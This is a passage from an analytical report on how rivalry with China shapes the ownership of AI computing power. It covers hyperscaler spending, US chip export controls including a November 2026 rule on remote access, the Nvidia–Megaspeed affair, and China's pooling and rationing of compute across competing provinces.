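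Hyperscalers were gaining on smaller owners well before the AI boom, including in ordinary computing. Companies' own premises held 56 per cent of the world's data-centre capacity in 2018 and hold 32 per cent now, while hyperscalers hold 48 per cent, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group reported by Network World. Much of the hyperscalers' capacity runs payrolls, shops and websites, which have nothing to do with a contest with China.

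The use of AI chips also suggests that fear of a Chinese lead in frontier AI was not the main reason for the build-out. If it had been, most of the new chips should have gone to frontier developers, but Epoch AI estimates that the five largest used less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Customers, investors and the fall in AI shares

Customers want more computing power than the companies can supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports an estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, is growing about tenfold a year while supply grows three- to fourfold. Chip rental prices have risen even though the stock of chips has been roughly tripling every year, which is hard to explain unless demand is growing even faster.

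Some of this demand depends on investors, however. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* attributes over $1 trillion of the big cloud companies' roughly $2 trillion in unfilled orders to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have raised large sums from investors to sign such contracts. Nvidia is also a major investor in companies that buy its chips. If investors lost confidence, both the orders and the money to fill them could shrink.

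Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet lost almost $900 billion of market value after publishing their third-quarter results in autumn 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Ukrainian report on figures from the Financial Times. They had spent $207 billion on capital investment in the quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell from $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta combined. Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent.

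The companies did not cut their plans. They still intended to spend $232 billion in the last quarter, and Bank of America's forecast for hyperscalers in 2027 goes as high as $1,163 billion. Keeping their plans is weak evidence that finance doesn't matter, because they had signed many of the contracts long before the shares fell. They now need outside money more than they did. Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta planned to raise $95 billion with support from chip companies. Data-centre companies had indicated in July that they might slow down if necessary, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*.

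A longer slump would probably hurt the financially weaker owners first. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow in the third quarter, while Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow until 2028 and plans to rely partly on suppliers' credit and customers' advance payments. If Oracle and the smaller cloud companies stopped building while Microsoft continued, ownership would become more concentrated, as it did among American weapons makers when defence budgets fell and they merged.

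### Stargate, permits and federal land

The best-known case of government help is Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. President Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, beside the heads of the three companies. He named China as a competitor and promised to use emergency declarations to help the companies get electricity.

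Work on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, was under way before that announcement. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) report in *The Compute Coalition* that OpenAI switched on the first phase after thirteen months, and that the site was running more than 200 megawatts of computing capacity by December 2025, so work must have begun in 2024, before Trump took office. Trump gained a large investment to announce and the company heads gained his public backing, but neither side gave up much in return.

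Stargate also made Oracle a large owner of computing power, and OpenAI became less dependent on Microsoft. Oracle's capital spending rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Oracle carries much of the risk. By the end of May 2026 it had about $273 billion of obligations outside its reported debt, which Singh attributes to long leases for Stargate in *Inside $1.46 trn AI spending spree reshaping the world's biggest tech firms*.

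Faster permits could save data-centre developers hundreds of millions of dollars. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its lifetime. They found that a year's delay would reduce that value by about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices ($441 million) or the loss of typical state tax incentives ($338 million). In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data-centre projects that cost at least $500 million or need more than 100 megawatts, and to make federal land available. President Biden had ordered agencies in January 2025 to lease federal sites for AI data centres, so the policy had support in both parties.

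These measures favour large projects, but any company that can afford one may apply, including a newcomer. They also have a limited effect on the size of the build-out. In the model, saving a year adds about 5.5 per cent to the value of a site, while the four largest spenders were planning to raise their investment by more than half in 2026. The model may understate the national effect of permits, because a shortage of power can stop a project. But companies in the United States already build quickly mainly in places with favourable rules, such as Texas, and slowly in California, which suggests that state and local conditions matter a good deal.

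### What the companies would have built without China

Without a Chinese competitor, the same companies would probably have built most of these data centres, because customers were already waiting for capacity and each company feared losing them to the others. The rivalry with China may have sped up some projects, and officials can use it to argue against local opposition and regulation. It is hard to measure how much that argument has added to construction.

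The clearest effect of the rivalry is on the supply of chips. American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese buyers, and 80,000 Hours points out that other customers, mostly American, take them instead. This gives the American bloc more computing power, but it doesn't necessarily favour the biggest owners. Nvidia reported that its sales to smaller customers grew faster than its sales to hyperscalers in the quarter to January 2026, after tighter controls had led it to pause official exports to China.

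## American chip export controls and the bargaining over them

Export controls are the clearest case of the rivalry with China deciding who gets AI chips. An export control forbids selling listed goods or services abroad without a government licence, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the licences for chips. BIS decides which countries and which kinds of company need a licence, so the controls can shift computing power within the American bloc as well as keep it from China. Officials and chipmakers can also bargain over the controls.

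### From October 2022 to the diffusion rule

In October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. A year later BIS tightened the limits and barred exporters from supplying such chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The wording left open whether a Chinese company could rent time on chips another company owned abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, as data centres there sold computing power to Chinese customers.

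The Biden administration tried to set worldwide rules for chip exports with the AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Eighteen allies could buy almost freely, China and other arms-embargoed countries could buy practically nothing, and each country in between, such as India, Israel or Poland, had a national cap. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes an authorisation that would have let operators from the United States and some allied countries build data centres almost anywhere without further licences. Holders had to keep at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group.

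Those percentages favoured large operators. A company that wanted 20,000 chips in India under this authorisation would have needed at least 286,000 worldwide (20,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 286,000), and only a handful of companies own that many. Local firms in India or Poland had to compete with other importers for what was left of the national cap, unless they won a separate national authorisation. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025), a guide for such firms, calculated that such an authorisation would give a company more than six times the computing power allowed to its entire country.

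In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Chipmakers and partner governments had protested, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, praised the decision as "a great reversal of a wrong policy", according to Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). The rule had little time to change who owned chips. The episode is still good evidence that a policy aimed at China can favour the largest operators by design, and that the dominant chip seller may fight such a policy because it wants as many buyers as possible.

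### The rule of November 2026

Renting through third countries continued for another eighteen months. On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule to restrict it, which took effect three days later. In its announcement, BIS (2026) refers to "super intelligence" chips. American officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

The main provision concerns data centres outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, companies headquartered in China more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is Chinese, and to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. TPP multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, by the length in bits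 of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the limit converts as follows:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP for one H100

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

That is less than 4 per cent of the 20,000-chip Amazon cluster described earlier. The diffusion rule had let each buyer outside the embargoed countries import up to 26,900,000 TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. That limit covered purchases, while the new one covers computing power provided to Chinese companies, so they are not directly comparable. Still, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low".

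BIS also tried to close the obvious ways around the rule. Operators cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work between several sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads. If a data centre refuses to provide enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a violation. An operator that imported its chips lawfully also needs permission if it later starts renting them to a Chinese company. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, and BIS will judge applications case by case.

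One potentially large exemption covers computing power that a Chinese company uses only to rank, filter or suggest products and content. Operators need no licence for this use if the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, runs some of the world's biggest recommendation systems. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* identifies ByteDance as the probable source of 69 per cent of revenue at DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres used by Chinese companies in Johor, Malaysia. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, but outsiders cannot easily check what a rented chip is doing.

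The rule also requires a licence for any shipment of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever the buyer intends to do with them. BIS considers these countries likely places for smugglers to divert chips. The requirement does not apply if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. Exporters who use this exclusion must report each month who bought the chips, how many they bought and where the chips went (National Law Review, 2026).

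A third group of provisions affects chip designers. Manufacturers now need a licence to hand over certain advanced chips unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as "authorized". According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), designers from Israel cannot qualify as authorized and will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. Israel is an American partner, so this is a clear case of a bloc member losing access, and it may slow some of Nvidia's potential competitors.

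The legal basis of the rule is uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported a bill that would give it power over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited some of these rentals, such as when a Chinese company used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Operators who relied on the earlier advice may well sue.

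### Does the exclusion favour American hyperscalers?

American buyers are exempt only from the licences for the five countries. They are still subject to the limit on serving Chinese customers, so Microsoft or Oracle needs permission to serve them from Malaysia, just as a Malaysian company does. American owners therefore lose business under this part of the rule too. In early November, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to the Chinese internet company Tencent after American officials expressed concern.

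American buyers have the advantage of speed. A Singaporean cloud company has to apply and wait, while an American competitor nearby can take delivery as soon as Nvidia has the chips. ChinaTalk describes BIS as remarkably slow and reports that its processing times have risen steeply. The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues showed that delay is expensive for American data centres. Costs in Southeast Asia differ, but a wait of several months could decide which company wins a large customer. Local owners might respond by leasing their buildings to American companies or selling their businesses to an American parent.

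The exclusion depends on a company's nationality, not its size, so CoreWeave or a new American start-up qualifies on the same terms as Microsoft. Hyperscalers would still gain most, because few other American companies build large data centres abroad. The exclusion would then add to an advantage that came from economies of scale.

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s abroad in large clusters, mostly in Johor. The American bloc had roughly 19 million at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. If that stock has kept tripling each year, it was about 50 million by November 2026, and the chips rented to Chinese companies would be between 2 and 3 per cent of it. If the five largest American owners took over all of those chips, their combined share would rise by no more than that. New purchases could add a similar amount. ByteDance and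 the Chinese cloud company Alibaba had applied to put 1.12 million Nvidia H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without deciding them.

Early evidence suggests that who uses the chips is changing more than who owns them. In The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026), Ronit Jain, head of the computing exchange Liquid Compute, said smaller cloud companies in Asia were trying to sell spare capacity to American buyers. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell by 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. If this continues, computing power may become a little cheaper for smaller developers, contrary to the fifth premise. But Jain also said prices began falling in October, before the rule came out, so something else was probably contributing.

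The licensing records will provide better evidence. The monthly reports will show how many chips American buyers take into the five countries, and the licence decisions will show how many chips other buyers receive and how long they wait. Researchers could then compare the five countries with Japan or India, where the exclusion doesn't apply. If the hyperscalers' share rises in Malaysia and Thailand but not in Japan and India, the exclusion is the likely cause. If it rises at the same rate everywhere, economies of scale are the better explanation.

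American data centre owners may gain more from a gap in the rule than from the exclusion. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company that loses its rented chips in Johor could try to rent some in Virginia. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this. Until it does, the rule gives Chinese customers a reason to move from Asian owners to American ones, and hyperscalers own much of the American capacity.

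### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, models a deliberate version of that shift and compares two directions that Trump could take. In the transactional scenario, he strikes a deal with China that sends Chinese demand for rented computing power to American hyperscalers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, suppress smuggling and withdraw the licences for the H200, an Nvidia chip that BIS began to consider for sale to China in January 2026. Both scenarios assume that Washington ends the existing smuggling and unregulated renting.

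The ratios below divide the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese firms. The 2030 ratios depend on how well China expands its own chip production.

| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip production | 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

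Enforcement matters most if Chinese chipmaking goes badly. In that case, the American lead in computing power in 2030 would be more than three times as large under strict enforcement as under the transactional policy. If Chinese chipmaking goes well, it would be less than twice as large. These figures don't measure how capable each side's models are. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between strict enforcement and the transactional policy, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of technology executives in the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

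A transactional deal would be softer than strict enforcement of the export controls, but it would probably concentrate computing power more. Under such a deal, Chinese companies would pay American hyperscalers for computing power that they now rent from firms such as DayOne, and officials would choose which hyperscalers could sell it. Strict enforcement would increase the American bloc's lead without giving the hyperscalers that business. A government that cared only about beating China would prefer strict enforcement, so the pressure of the race and the interests of the largest cloud companies could favor different policies.

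### Licences for a share of revenue, and shares in Intel

In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia had no other buyers for the chip and wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory, according to Observer's *Nvidia Posts Record Revenue But Faces $4.5B Hit from China Chip Ban* (2025). Huang lobbied Trump in person, arguing that the United States was better off if China depended on American-designed chips, and in July the administration agreed to let the sales resume.

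Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed in August to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable chip in China. Trump said he had asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had bargained him down. Lawyers doubted that the arrangement was legal, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and Congress has barred the government from charging fees for licence applications.

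This meets the test of a bargain better than most of the announcements about data centres. The president could withhold the licences, Nvidia could offer money and a plausible argument about American interests, and they haggled over the price. But the deal didn't help anyone in the American bloc gather computing power, because the chips were going to China. According to The Cipher Brief, critics fear that American companies will end up financing the Chinese AI industry that replaces them.

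The deal also brought in little money. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a television interview that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that angry Chinese officials told companies not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips.

In December 2025 Trump offered the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 per cent of the revenue. BIS wrote the policy into a rule in January 2026. Under the rule, shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and sellers must not divert factory capacity from American customers (Federal Register, 2026). These conditions protect small American buyers as well as large ones, so they keep chips in the bloc without favouring the hyperscalers.

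The government acquired its stake in Intel, an American chip designer and manufacturer, through a similar negotiation in the same month as the 15 per cent deal. Trump publicly called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign because of Tan's investments in Chinese companies. They met a few days later, and within about two weeks Intel had agreed to sell the government roughly 10 per cent of its shares for $8.9 billion. The money came from subsidies that the government had already awarded but not yet paid. Intel also gained the president's support, and Tan kept his job.

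Fear of China was a stronger motive for the US government's stake in Intel than for the H20 deal, because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips and Intel is the main American-owned alternative. But the purpose of the stake was to keep another manufacturer in business, much like the armed services' Cold War practice of requiring a second supplier. If Intel succeeds, the supply of advanced chips will be less concentrated than it is now. The stake has had little direct effect on who holds computing power, since Intel sells few AI chips.

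### Megaspeed and Nvidia's chief executive

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. BIS began investigating in 2024 whether it had helped send them to China illegally, and later referred the matter to the Justice Department. Megaspeed said in December 2025 that there was "no evidence" of such exports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 13 November 2026 that his department, the State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export control list. The Commerce Department, which controlled the list, had not acted. Catalini and Rugaber (2026), in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*, call his remarks an unusually public rebuke.

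Accounts differ on why Commerce waited. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick* reports that a person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened. Lutnick has agreed to testify to the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December. The Justice Department's investigation is still open.

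Huang had resigned the day before Bessent spoke, after reports of a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of spying for China. China denied the allegation. Treasury and the National Security Council then took over the policy. They wrote the November rule and directed BIS to issue it, as the official announcement records. On 23 November, Commerce finally put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the list.

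On the same day, Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Huang, only days after rejecting an offer for him to return. Trump had publicly called for his reinstatement. Vice President JD Vance helped make the case to the directors, according to a person quoted in WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026), and Trump said that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang and no security risk in his return. Trump also told Nvidia to continue investigating internally whether it had complied with export controls.

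The affair supports the claim that elites bargain over these decisions. Two cabinet secretaries, a few White House officials and the head of one company largely determined whether Asian cloud companies could keep selling to China. The affair gives much less support to the idea that fear of China drives the decisions. Four parts of the government wanted to act against Megaspeed, but Commerce held them off for months, until a scandal weakened Commerce's position. Without the scandal, the November rule might have come much later or been weaker.

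It is also unclear what the White House received for helping Huang. Trump described the reinstatement as good for the country, and neither side has announced a deal. The best evidence of one would be a change in enforcement, such as quick approvals for Nvidia's customers in Johor or a generous reading of the exemption for recommendation systems. Bessent, the official who had pushed hardest for action, said on 20 November that the government did not need to restrict older Nvidia chips any further (Associated Press, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). So the H200 sales Huang had wanted survived the crackdown on renting.

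### Protecting the lead or speeding up China

Supporters of controls argue that chips are China's main weakness in AI. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip sales and nobody smuggled any. If China bought the B30A, a chip Nvidia proposed for the Chinese market, the ratio would fall below 4. The 31-fold estimate is an upper limit because smuggling certainly took place.

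Chinese developers' release schedules suggest that the new rule is already hurting them. Lin (2026) reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that the developer Zhipu might have to postpone its GLM-5.5 model, expected in November, until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, another developer, said that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that the rule adds six months to the American lead in computing power. In its model, each further 10 per cent of China's renting that the rule stops adds a little over a month, so the rule would have to stop roughly half of that renting to add six months.

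Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argues against the controls. Shine's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* reports that in May 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 per cent to 50 per cent in about four years, and that the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster. Nvidia gains from selling to China, but his argument doesn't depend on its motives. When Chinese developers cannot buy Nvidia chips, Huawei gets their orders and learns from their complaints. Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model on Huawei chips. If it succeeds, that would be strong evidence that China can train frontier models without Nvidia.

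Supporters of controls can reply that Beijing wants its own chip industry whatever Washington does. Their best example is the H20, which Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying when the sale was legal. Opponents of controls can point out that Chinese companies still want American chips. ByteDance and Alibaba asked for 1.12 million H200s in 2026 despite Beijing's campaign, and each of those orders would have been a sale Huawei didn't make. So American sales probably would slow Huawei down, though by less than Huang suggests, because Beijing can restrict purchases again.

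Rhodium Group's ratios allow a rough test of how much that slowing would help the United States. Suppose Huang is completely right that strict controls would make Chinese chip production succeed and that sales would keep it weak. The United States would then have five times as much computing power as China in 2030 under either policy, but its lead in 2027 would be larger under strict enforcement, at 12 to 1 compared with 7 to 1 under sales. If Huang is only partly right, strict enforcement would also give the United States a larger lead in 2030. The test assumes that the sales would take the transactional form in Rhodium Group's scenario. It also stops in 2030, when China would be in a much better position with a working chip industry than without one.

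The dispute is largely about when a lead in computing power matters most. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who expects the restrictions to lead China to win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term". People who think that full recursive self-improvement is a few years away see the years to 2030 as decisive, and would accept a stronger Huawei afterwards. Huang and others who expect AI to develop gradually, like most earlier technologies, care more about whose chips the world will use in the 2030s.

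## China's pooling of computing power and its competing provinces

Chinese officials are trying to pool the country's computing power, while provincial and city governments compete to attract data centres and AI companies. American export controls make good AI chips scarce in China, which gives officials there a stronger reason to ration computing power than American officials have. China still has at least seven companies training large AI models in competition with one another, although one would most expect rivalry with the United States to lead to consolidation in a one-party state that can give orders to banks, chip factories and telephone companies.

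### The national computing network

In February 2022 the government launched "East Data, West Computing", a programme to send data from crowded eastern cities for processing in provinces with cheap land and electricity. It has eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centres. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes the wider project, the National Integrated Computing Network, as a way to pool computing resources across public and private data centres. In April 2026 the party leadership made the network one of six infrastructure priorities, alongside others such as the water and electricity networks.

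Owners keep their data centres, but the network connects them and sells their capacity through a national platform that is being extended to all 31 provincial-level regions. More than 200 providers offer computing services on the platform to over 10,000 business users, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). In September 2026 the industry ministry announced that it could monitor computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Officials therefore now know more about who has capacity. But as China Daily describes them, neither the platform nor the monitoring gives officials a right to take capacity from a private company.

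The government also has its own pool of computing power. In July 2026, the "core node" of a national supercomputing network opened in Zhengzhou, in central China, with more than 100,000 AI processors for outside users (Global Times, *China's national supercomputing internet 'core node' goes online*, 2026). The article does not name the processors' manufacturer.

Liu Yunjie, a network scientist, argued in the party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026 that because China cannot buy the best chips, it should connect many weaker sites until they work like one large computer. Ordinary internet connections are too unreliable for this. Liu writes that transmission efficiency falls by half once more than 0.5 per cent of data packets are lost. With better networks, he says, Chinese tests trained large models across sites 2,000 kilometres apart at 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single site. Independent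 tests would be better evidence, because Liu is chief scientist of a laboratory that develops such networks, as Ginger River Review notes in *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*, its translation of the article.

### What the official figures mean

At the end of September 2026 China had 2,592 exaflops of AI computing capacity, 146 per cent more than a year earlier, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026), a Bulgarian report on figures from a Chinese industry conference. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. The same report gives a total of 52 AI data centres with more than 10,000 chips each and a forecast of nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030.

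The total is hard to interpret because a chip performs more calculations per second when the numbers are shorter. An H100 manages about 0.99 petaflops (thousandths of an exaflop) on 16-bit numbers. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* equates 190 exaflops in the province of Guizhou with about 47,000 H100s, which implies roughly 4 petaflops per chip on less precise arithmetic. The national total therefore converts in two very different ways:

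2,592,000 petaflops ÷ 0.99 ≈ 2.6 million H100s

2,592,000 petaflops ÷ 4 ≈ 650,000 H100s

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which is within this range, though the estimate is nine months older. The official figure can't be checked against it without knowing which kind of arithmetic the Chinese statisticians assumed. The official figure also measures capacity, so it includes unused chips.

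Spending figures are just as hard to interpret. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main planning agency, cited estimates of 4 trillion yuan (about $600 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030. A month earlier, Bloomberg had reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a five-year plan worth about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion). Under this plan, two state-owned telephone companies, China Mobile and China Telecom, would run most of the data centres, and domestic suppliers such as Huawei would provide at least 80 per cent of the technology. The government has not confirmed the plan, and its details may change (Avcioglu 2026, *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*). The two figures may cover some of the same projects, so they should not be added together. Even the larger figure,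 which covers five years, is less than the four largest American spenders planned to invest in 2026 alone.

The state also puts money directly into companies. A national AI fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and the Bank of China announced plans in January 2025 for 1 trillion yuan in AI funding. A third chip industry fund began in May 2024 with $47.5 billion, according to Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*.

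### Who gets the scarce chips

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, cannot make enough advanced processors to meet demand. *America's chip restrictions are biting in China*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint in November 2025, cites anonymous sources who said that officials had begun to intervene in how SMIC distributed its output, trying to give priority to Huawei, which sells AI chips and rents out computing power. Economies of scale do not explain this, because other Chinese chip designers wanted the same production lines and could have bid for them. The ministry, SMIC and Huawei did not comment.

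Officials also ration foreign chips, which are scarce partly because China has blocked imports. Soon after Trump offered Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese buyers, Chinese customs officers were told to block it. In January 2026 officials were considering rules that would make companies justify each purchase and let the authorities decide who qualified, according to IBTimes UK's *China Moves to Rein in NVIDIA H200 Chips*. In July officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they explained how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Few seem to have arrived. Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 in China by May, and in July American officials called the number shipped "trivial".

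By keeping Nvidia chips out despite a shortage of computing power, Chinese officials seem to be giving up some AI capability now so that Huawei and its domestic competitors have guaranteed customers later. Phelix Lee, an analyst quoted in The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing's tech push* (2026), thinks that Jensen Huang's case for selling Nvidia chips to China alerted officials to the danger of depending on foreign technology.

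Officials also push buyers towards domestic chips in other ways. They have told state-owned data centres to stop using Nvidia's products, and some centres have removed chips already running. The city of Beijing refunds 40 per cent of the cost of computing on Chinese chips and 30 per cent on foreign ones. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey in June 2026, Chinese companies expected to spend 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets on domestic products over the following year, up from 30 per cent at the time. After the American rule of November 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance moved part of their planned 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic suppliers, according to TechNode's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly shift AI chip budgets to domestic suppliers* (2026).

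The three big companies are best placed to cope with the shortage. They are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones. Alibaba can also train its models on chips from its own subsidiary, T-Head. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* describes a much worse outlook for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), which have no other business to pay for a delay. A small developer that loses its rented chips in Malaysia has to find replacements after its largest competitors have placed their orders.

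### Why there is no single national developer

Chinese officials have less reason to choose one developer if they do not expect one model to win. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to integrate AI deeply into 70 per cent of six areas of the economy and administration by 2027, and 90 per cent by 2030. American Affairs notes that the plan does not mention America or competition. According to RAND, discussion in Beijing is mainly about industrial uses, though Chinese leaders also want military capabilities. Widespread use is easier with several suppliers and low prices than with one protected champion. This could change, because according to American Affairs there are new reasons to believe that party officials take superintelligence seriously.

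The political system also leads provinces to start rival projects. A province that wants money from the national AI fund usually has to commit some of its own. Its officials are then accountable for the results, and they win promotion through visible achievements in industries the central government favours. When one province finds a policy that works, others copy it.

Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hangzhou and many other local governments now issue computing vouchers, which the NDRC encouraged in December 2023. A voucher typically pays 30 to 60 per cent of the cost of renting computing power to train a model. Most are worth between $140,000 and $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. These sums are tiny next to the cost of a frontier model, but they help small companies rent chips without an investment from a hyperscaler. Hangzhou is home to both Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the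 city benefits when either of these direct competitors succeeds.

Poorer provinces specialise in running data centres, at least for now. Guizhou has cheap hydroelectric power and more than fifty data centres, but no important AI developer. Inner Mongolia nearly quadrupled its computing capacity in less than two years, to 363 exaflops in August 2026. Xinhua's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026) reports that the region does not want to remain a "landlord of data centers" and is trying to attract AI applications too. If other western provinces do the same, the division of labour that Beijing designed will give way to more competition.

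The companies themselves compete for staff and users. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, first sought outside investment after competitors began hiring away its researchers, so that he could give employees shares. One researcher, Luo Fuli, left to lead a model team at the phone maker Xiaomi. In May 2024 a cheap DeepSeek model set off a price war in which Alibaba cut some prices by as much as 97 per cent and Baidu made two of its models free.

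Low prices attract users, whose requests take up scarce chips. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that daily demand consumed the vast majority of its computing power and left little for research, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). If officials merged the developers, they could free chips for one very large training run, but they would lose the competition that has kept several Chinese models close to the frontier.

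Most Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models (the numbers learned in training), so anyone can download and run them. DeepSeek released its V4 models this way in April 2026, under a licence that allows almost any use. An American government evaluation put the larger version about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek claimed a gap of two to three months, according to Tech Times' *China's State AI Fund Backs DeepSeek in Up-to-$4 Billion Round* (2026).

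Open release suits a developer with few chips, because customers can run the model on their own chips. It also lets competitors start from the best published model, which makes it harder for anyone to monopolise the market. But it reduces developers' income. 80,000 Hours estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. Developers still need chips to train the next model, so those that give their products away depend on investors, and increasingly on the state.

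### Waste, and the warnings from the centre

RAND judged in 2025 that China's policy would speed up its AI industry but was partly wasteful, citing the inefficient allocation of chips to companies as an example. That July, Xi Jinping asked whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

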